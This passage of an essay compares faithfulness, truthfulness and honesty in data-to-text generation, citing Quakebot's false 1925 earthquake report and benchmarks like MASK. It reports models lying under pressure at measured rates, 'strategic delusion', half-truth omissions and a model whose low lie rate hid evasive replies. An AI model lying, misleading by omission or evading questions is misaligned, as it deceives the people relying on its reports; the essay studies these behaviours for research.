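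The task can't explain these differences either, since the GEM systems were also turning triples into text. But the GEM systems used older models, and many of the facts they were given were probably better known. A model that never learned an obscure Czech fact has no knowledge that conflicts with a false version of it. The low accuracy in the classification test suggests that the models often hadn't learned the facts.

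Some models are less likely to repeat a wrong answer when the fact it contradicts is well known. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models factual questions after showing them a sentence with a wrong answer. Llama 4 Maverick repeated the wrong answer for 94.7 per cent of questions about obscure subjects but only 72.0 per cent of those about popular ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so for 98.7 per cent of questions even about popular subjects.

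The models resisted more when the conversation already contained their own answer to the question. The rate for popular subjects then fell to 71.7 per cent for Claude and 71.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. In data-to-text generation, a model isn't normally asked for such an answer first.

The task can also make a large difference. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models on several tasks using the same facts. False passages made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence. But when GPT-5.2 had to answer multiple-choice questions using only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible false passages than with passages that matched its beliefs. GPT-5.2 is newer than any model in the GEM competition, so model age can't be the whole explanation.

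Kochelka and colleagues may have found so little because putting a few triples into words is closer to copying than to answering such questions. However, Sun and colleagues also chose facts about which each model gave consistent answers, and some of their false passages were absurd, such as one that attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party.

The choice of judge fully explains why the same Czech and Slovak texts produced gaps of 0.049 and 0.177. The task is a likely reason for the larger effects in question answering. Older models and better-known facts are both plausible explanations for the GEM results, but no study has varied them separately.

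### What the classifications reveal about belief

A model's classification of an input is weak evidence of what it believes. Qwen3.5 9B gave the same answer all five times for only 28.4 per cent of the inputs, which doesn't suggest settled beliefs. Gemma 4 E4B classified 92 per cent of the inputs as factual, although only 36 per cent were. It may have tended to accept any claim in the prompt.

Each classification also covered a set of up to nine triples, so it couldn't show which fact a model doubted. Sun and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a fact as a belief only if the model chose it under several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully remove the effect of models' tendency to agree with the user.

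Classification and writing were separate tasks, so a model might recognise a false date when asked about it, yet never compare the date with its memory while writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, used as a generator, classified 49.3 per cent of the inputs correctly and scored 4.94 on factual data and 4.91 on counterfactual data. When it reported false data faithfully, it may have disbelieved the data, not known the true facts, or never considered whether the data was true.

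The researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off or set to low. A model that reasons before it writes might detect more contradictions, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would then correct the data, add a warning or report it unchanged.

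## Is a generator that is faithful to its data honest?

A generator that is faithful to its data isn't necessarily honest, because faithfulness only requires its text to agree with the source. Honesty requires a speaker to say only what it believes and not try to mislead. A template system can be faithful without believing anything, and a language model can report a table accurately whether or not it believes what the table says. Results on faithfulness are therefore only indirect evidence about honesty, although researchers could adapt the same tests to study honesty directly.

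### Source, world and belief

A reader can compare a text with its source, with the world, or with what the speaker believes. Faithfulness concerns the source. For the world and belief, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards that AI systems' statements should meet, give definitions in logical notation. In words, and with faithfulness put in the same form, they are:

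- **Faithful:** if the system states S, the source supports S.
- **Truthful:** if the system states S, S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, it believes S.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, S is true.

An honest system states only what it believes, so it is truthful if its beliefs are true. Similarly, a faithful system is truthful if its source is accurate. An error in the source can therefore lead a faithful system to state something false, just as a false belief can mislead an honest one.

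None of these rules requires a system to say anything. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements would satisfy all of their rules. Similarly, a text can be completely faithful to its data while leaving out nearly all of it.

The table shows that a text can meet one of the three standards and fail another. In the second and third rows, the data contain a false date for a battle, but the model has learned the correct one.

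| What happens | Faithful? | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A template system repeats a false record | Yes | No | The question does not apply |
| A model gives the right date instead | No | Yes | Yes, as a claim about the battle |
| A model repeats the false date | Yes | No | No, as a claim about the battle |
| A model invents a home crowd, and there happened to be one | No | Yes | No, if it had no belief about the venue |

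Whether it is honest to repeat the database's false date for the Battle of White Mountain depends on what readers take the text to mean. If they understand it as "according to the database", repeating the date is honest, and silently correcting it, as Llama 4 Scout did, misinforms anyone who wants to know what the database contains. The model could avoid misleading readers about either the battle or the database by giving the recorded date and adding that it looks wrong, but a strict measure of faithfulness would count that comment as an unsupported addition.

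### The earthquake of 1925

On 21 June 2017 the Los Angeles Times published a report of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara. Quakebot, the program behind the 2014 story about the Beverly Hills earthquake, produced the report. The Santa Barbara earthquake had happened on 29 June 1925. According to the Anchorage Daily News article *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017), researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting its location when they accidentally triggered an email alert from the US Geological Survey (USGS). The Times story appeared a minute later.

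The newspaper told iMediaEthics that Quakebot's posts relied on the USGS alone and that an editor reviewed each one. If an editor reviewed this one, the review must have been brief. The USGS website had the right year, 1925, but the agency's email system had changed it to 2025.

A copy of the alert posted under Boing Boing's *LA Times accidentally reports 6.8 earthquake in Santa Barbara* (2017) gives the date as 29 June 2025, eight years in the future. According to Gizmodo (2017), the Times story reported an earthquake at 4:51 p.m., about when the alert went out, so it may not have repeated the 2025 date. If it did not, Quakebot was faithful to the alert's magnitude and location but not to its date.

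Comparing the story with the alert would not have revealed that there was no earthquake. Someone would have had to check the USGS website or write a rule to reject future dates. Few other news organisations reacted to the alert, and the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* attributes this to the odd date. The USGS later began having a person confirm such alerts. Sources can be wrong in other fields too, and *Natural Language Generation* lists unreliable sensor data among the difficulties of generating medical texts.

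The story was false, but nobody lied. Tissari (2023), in a review of *The Oxford Handbook of Lying*, quotes a standard definition under which a speaker lies by asserting something while actively believing the opposite. Quakebot had no beliefs, so it could not lie in this sense. In the same handbook, the philosopher Julia Staffel says a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to deceive. The Times did not believe the story was false, and it did not intend to deceive.

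Evans and colleagues suggest a standard that doesn't depend on belief. They call a statement a "negligent falsehood" if it is unacceptably likely to be false and the AI system that made it could feasibly have recognised this. They would usually excuse an error caused by misleading outside information, but even a simple program could detect a date eight years in the future. They had much more general systems than Quakebot in mind, so the example only illustrates how the standard would work.

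### Can a system without beliefs lie?

A template system can mislead readers, but it can't lie in the usual sense. Taken literally, the rule for honesty would make every such system dishonest, because these systems make statements without believing them. It seems more sensible to say that honesty doesn't apply to a system without beliefs, and to ask instead whether the people who wrote the templates were honest.

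The same gap makes some hallucinations hard to classify. If a language model adds "before a home crowd" without any belief about the venue, it isn't lying, because it doesn't believe the game was elsewhere. But it isn't being honest either, because it has asserted something it doesn't believe.

It is unclear which AI systems have beliefs, so Evans and colleagues redefine an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. A template system could lie in this sense. Suppose a ticket seller's program tries out many closing sentences and keeps the one that sells the most tickets, "Only a few seats are left". The program would print this sentence for half-empty arenas too, even if nobody had checked whether it was true.

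Evans and colleagues also give several reasons for enforcing truthfulness instead of honesty:

- A developer could avoid detection by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify.
- A company could mislead people through an honest spokesperson who doesn't know what her colleagues know. A network of AI systems could do the same.
- A system rewarded both for honesty and for a useful falsehood could learn to believe the falsehood. They call this "strategic delusion".

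A faithful generator is in a position similar to a spokesperson's. If a company gives it a false table, it can report every cell correctly and still help the company deceive its customers.

### Departing from the facts on purpose

Developers can also deliberately make a system depart from accurate data. In the 1990s, *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* could cite no generation system built to make false statements, and said that making one would have taken explicit programming. The closest case was Jameson's system Imp, which biased its statements to mislead people without lying.

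Van Deemter and Reiter (2018) examine such departures alongside accidental ones in *Lying and computational linguistics*, a chapter of the Oxford handbook that they summarise in *"Lying" in computer-generated texts*. They think accidental errors are probably inevitable, because all software has bugs and systems that learn from text can pick up false claims or familiar word pairs. Omissions are inevitable because a short text can't include everything, and a program can't be sure what a doctor will find most relevant.

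They also argue that a system should sometimes hide or distort information. Marketing texts normally leave out a product's faults. In their own work on summaries about sick babies for friends and family, they considered an elderly grandmother with a heart condition. They think the system probably shouldn't tell her that the baby may die, because the news could trigger a heart attack.

Hiding the danger and distorting it would have different effects on a measure of faithfulness. Suppose the data show that the baby may die, and the system chooses between two invented messages:

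> The baby is in intensive care, and nurses are watching her closely.

> The baby is in no danger.

The second message contradicts the data, so a good measure would reject it. The first is faithful and true, but the grandmother might conclude from it that the baby will recover. A measure of coverage would flag the missing risk only if someone had listed it as a fact to report, and here the developers have decided the system should omit it. A measure can't distinguish a kind omission from a manipulative one, because the wording of the message may be the same in both cases.

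Whether the omission is right is a moral question. Protecting the grandmother's health is a strong reason for it, but she may want to know the truth, and the developers are guessing how she would react. Evans and colleagues' main standard would permit the omission because it forbids only falsehoods, not silence. Their broader ideal would forbid it if the system used true statements to mislead her. They also suggest asking a system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. The grandmother could ask a truthful chatbot this question, but she couldn't ask a printed report.

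It is also unclear whom the system owes honesty to. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) treats writing disinformation on request as an issue of harmlessness rather than honesty towards the user. On this view, a system that hides the risk at the hospital's request is honest with the hospital, and any wrong it does to the grandmother counts as harm rather than dishonesty. That seems too narrow for data-to-text generation, where the person who requests a text is often not the one who reads it.

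### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

To test honesty, researchers need evidence of what a model believes as well as what it says. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, collected more than 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to state a falsehood. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. (It was 11.4 per cent.) The test has three steps:

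1. The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
2. In a separate prompt, they put the model under pressure to say something else, for example in a press statement.
3. An LLM judge works out which answer each reply gives, and a program compares the answers.

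The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. For the poverty example, this gives four possible results:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |

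The model's statement in the last row is true, but it is still a lie. An ordinary fact-check would pass it and fail the statement in the row above, even though only that one is honest.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Among the ten whose rates they list, the share of situations in which a model lied ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but less honest, with a correlation of −0.60. These models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. But the opposite correlations are good evidence that accuracy and honesty are separate qualities, and that a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

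The method covers false statements but not deceptive omissions. The situations imply an intent to deceive, but the researchers did not check each reply for one. A model that avoids the question or has no consistent belief does not count as lying, so evasive models can score well. The automatic judging also adds errors, since its results agreed with manual labels in 86.4 per cent of 150 examples. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answer matched their label in 83.6 per cent of cases.

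Work from 2026 defines belief in similar ways. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* takes the majority of three neutral answers as a model's belief and compares it with the majority of three answers under pressure. The study also shows that a low lie rate can be misleading. One version of the model QwQ rarely lied after training, but 32 per cent of its reasoning under pressure never finished, and about 10 per cent of its replies answered a question the model had made up.

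*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the term "default belief" for the answer a model consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded the questions the model got wrong. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes cases in which a model believes something false.

Labels for lies can still be inaccurate. In one existing dataset, a model counted as possibly lying if it answered a question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly in a harmful one. *Did you lie?* (2026) used another model to check the dataset's answer key. The checker disagreed with the key for 34 per cent of the samples labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest. The checker can be wrong too, but some of the "lies" may have been correct answers that the key marked wrong.

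### Why data-to-text is a useful place to study honesty

The correct answer is much easier to establish for a box score than for a political controversy. If a text gives Reyes 7 rebounds and the box score lists 5, anyone can point to the error. A researcher can also change that cell and rerun the test thousands of times, keeping everything else the same, whereas nobody could vary the facts of a real controversy so freely. Kochelka and colleagues obtained more than 100,000 texts by changing the data this way.

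Data-to-text generation also allows comparisons with systems whose workings can be inspected. As Reiter explains in *Natural Language Generation*, rule-based systems make explicit decisions about content and language, so a developer can trace why a sentence appeared. Because these systems have no beliefs, they were a useful control in the tests on counterfactual data.

All this establishes what a text got wrong, but not why. If a model writes 7, the box score can't show whether it misread the table, followed a familiar phrase or chose to flatter Reyes. A rule-based control can show that a judge is biased, but it can't reveal a language model's motive. Still, anyone trying to show that a model meant to deceive must first rule out misreadings and biased judges.

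### Why it may reveal little about honesty

Many of the tests use only a few facts, and models may have seen the public datasets in training. Both are fair objections to WebNLG, but newer studies largely avoid these problems by using play-by-play records of recent games, freshly downloaded data and fictional facts. Still, even a long basketball record is more orderly than the mix of documents, conversation and general knowledge that an assistant may have to use.

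A more serious problem is that the model has no incentive to deceive, since it gains nothing by changing the price in a restaurant description. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of honesty, as it would be for a person reading out a bus timetable. Most studies also don't test what the model believes, and the classifications that Kochelka and colleagues collected were too inconsistent to settle the question.

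Researchers can add an incentive to misreport while keeping the known source. MASK already has a category that does this, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes as giving the model facts privately in its instructions while encouraging it to give the user a false account. In the invented game, the instructions could include the box score and say that Reyes's agent needs him to have had ten rebounds. If the model then tells a club that he had ten, a program can detect that this contradicts the box score it was given.

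However, this category doesn't separately test what the model believes, because the facts are already in the instructions. That is reasonable for an invented game, about which the model has no other information, but less safe for facts about real people, which the model may doubt. The category also shows only that the data-to-text setting could support tests of honesty. It doesn't make earlier results, which were obtained without pressure, evidence about honesty.

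Selective omission is the hardest objection to answer. Suppose South's website publishes this report:

> Okoro had 23 points and 17 rebounds for South, and Reyes was held to 5 rebounds.

Every figure is correct, but the report doesn't mention that South lost, so a fan might conclude that South won. Van Deemter describes a logical definition of such a "half-truth", by Sakama and colleagues, with five conditions: the speaker communicates p, the speaker does not communicate a further claim r, the hearer believes that r follows from p, p is true, and r is false. Here p is the report and r is "South won". The third condition is about what the hearer believes, so you can't establish it by comparing the text with the table.

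WebNLG studies count every missing fact as an omission, and most RotoWire studies don't treat missing facts as errors, so neither kind can show whether a model hides unfavourable facts. Researchers could compare what a model leaves out when writing for South's fans and for neutral readers. A difference wouldn't necessarily mean that the model was hiding facts, because fans may simply want to read more about their own players. Van Deemter and Reiter say that nobody yet has a reliable way to weigh one factual error against another, and a single hidden defeat could mislead readers more than several wrong rebound counts.

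### What carries over to assistants

How much of this carries over to an assistant depends on whether it has a definite source. Van Deemter's categories apply in full only when a text should express all its input. They apply in part to summaries, which should follow from the source but needn't include all of it. An answer to an open question or an essay has no clear input to compare it with, so a checker must judge whether the text is true and informative enough.

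Assistants that summarise a user's spreadsheet or report probably make the same kinds of error. They can attach a real number to the wrong name or add a plausible detail, since they generate text in the same way. The error rates are much less likely to be the same, because they vary with the model, the length of the input and how clearly the input labels each value.

The lessons about measurement should also apply to open questions. A judge that is harsher in one condition than another can create a false difference in honesty as easily as in faithfulness. Training against a measure that misses some errors can leave those errors in place. Fluent text can be wrong there too, and this may matter more because the reader often has no table to check the answer against.

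The accuracy of rule-based systems depends on developers knowing in advance what each sentence means and which data would make it true. An assistant that takes any question can't be made accurate this way, because nobody can list those conditions for every question.

A model's faithful reporting of false data is also poor evidence of how truthful it would be as an assistant. A data-to-text system should report the data it receives, but an assistant that accepted every false claim in a user's question would be untruthful. The same model could reasonably repeat the wrong date for a battle when converting a database into prose, and correct that date when it appears in a student's question.

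Finally, a low error rate on tables doesn't show that a model will be honest when it has a reason not to be. A high error rate doesn't show that it is dishonest either, because a model that credits Reyes with Okoro's 17 rebounds may just have taken the number from the wrong row.
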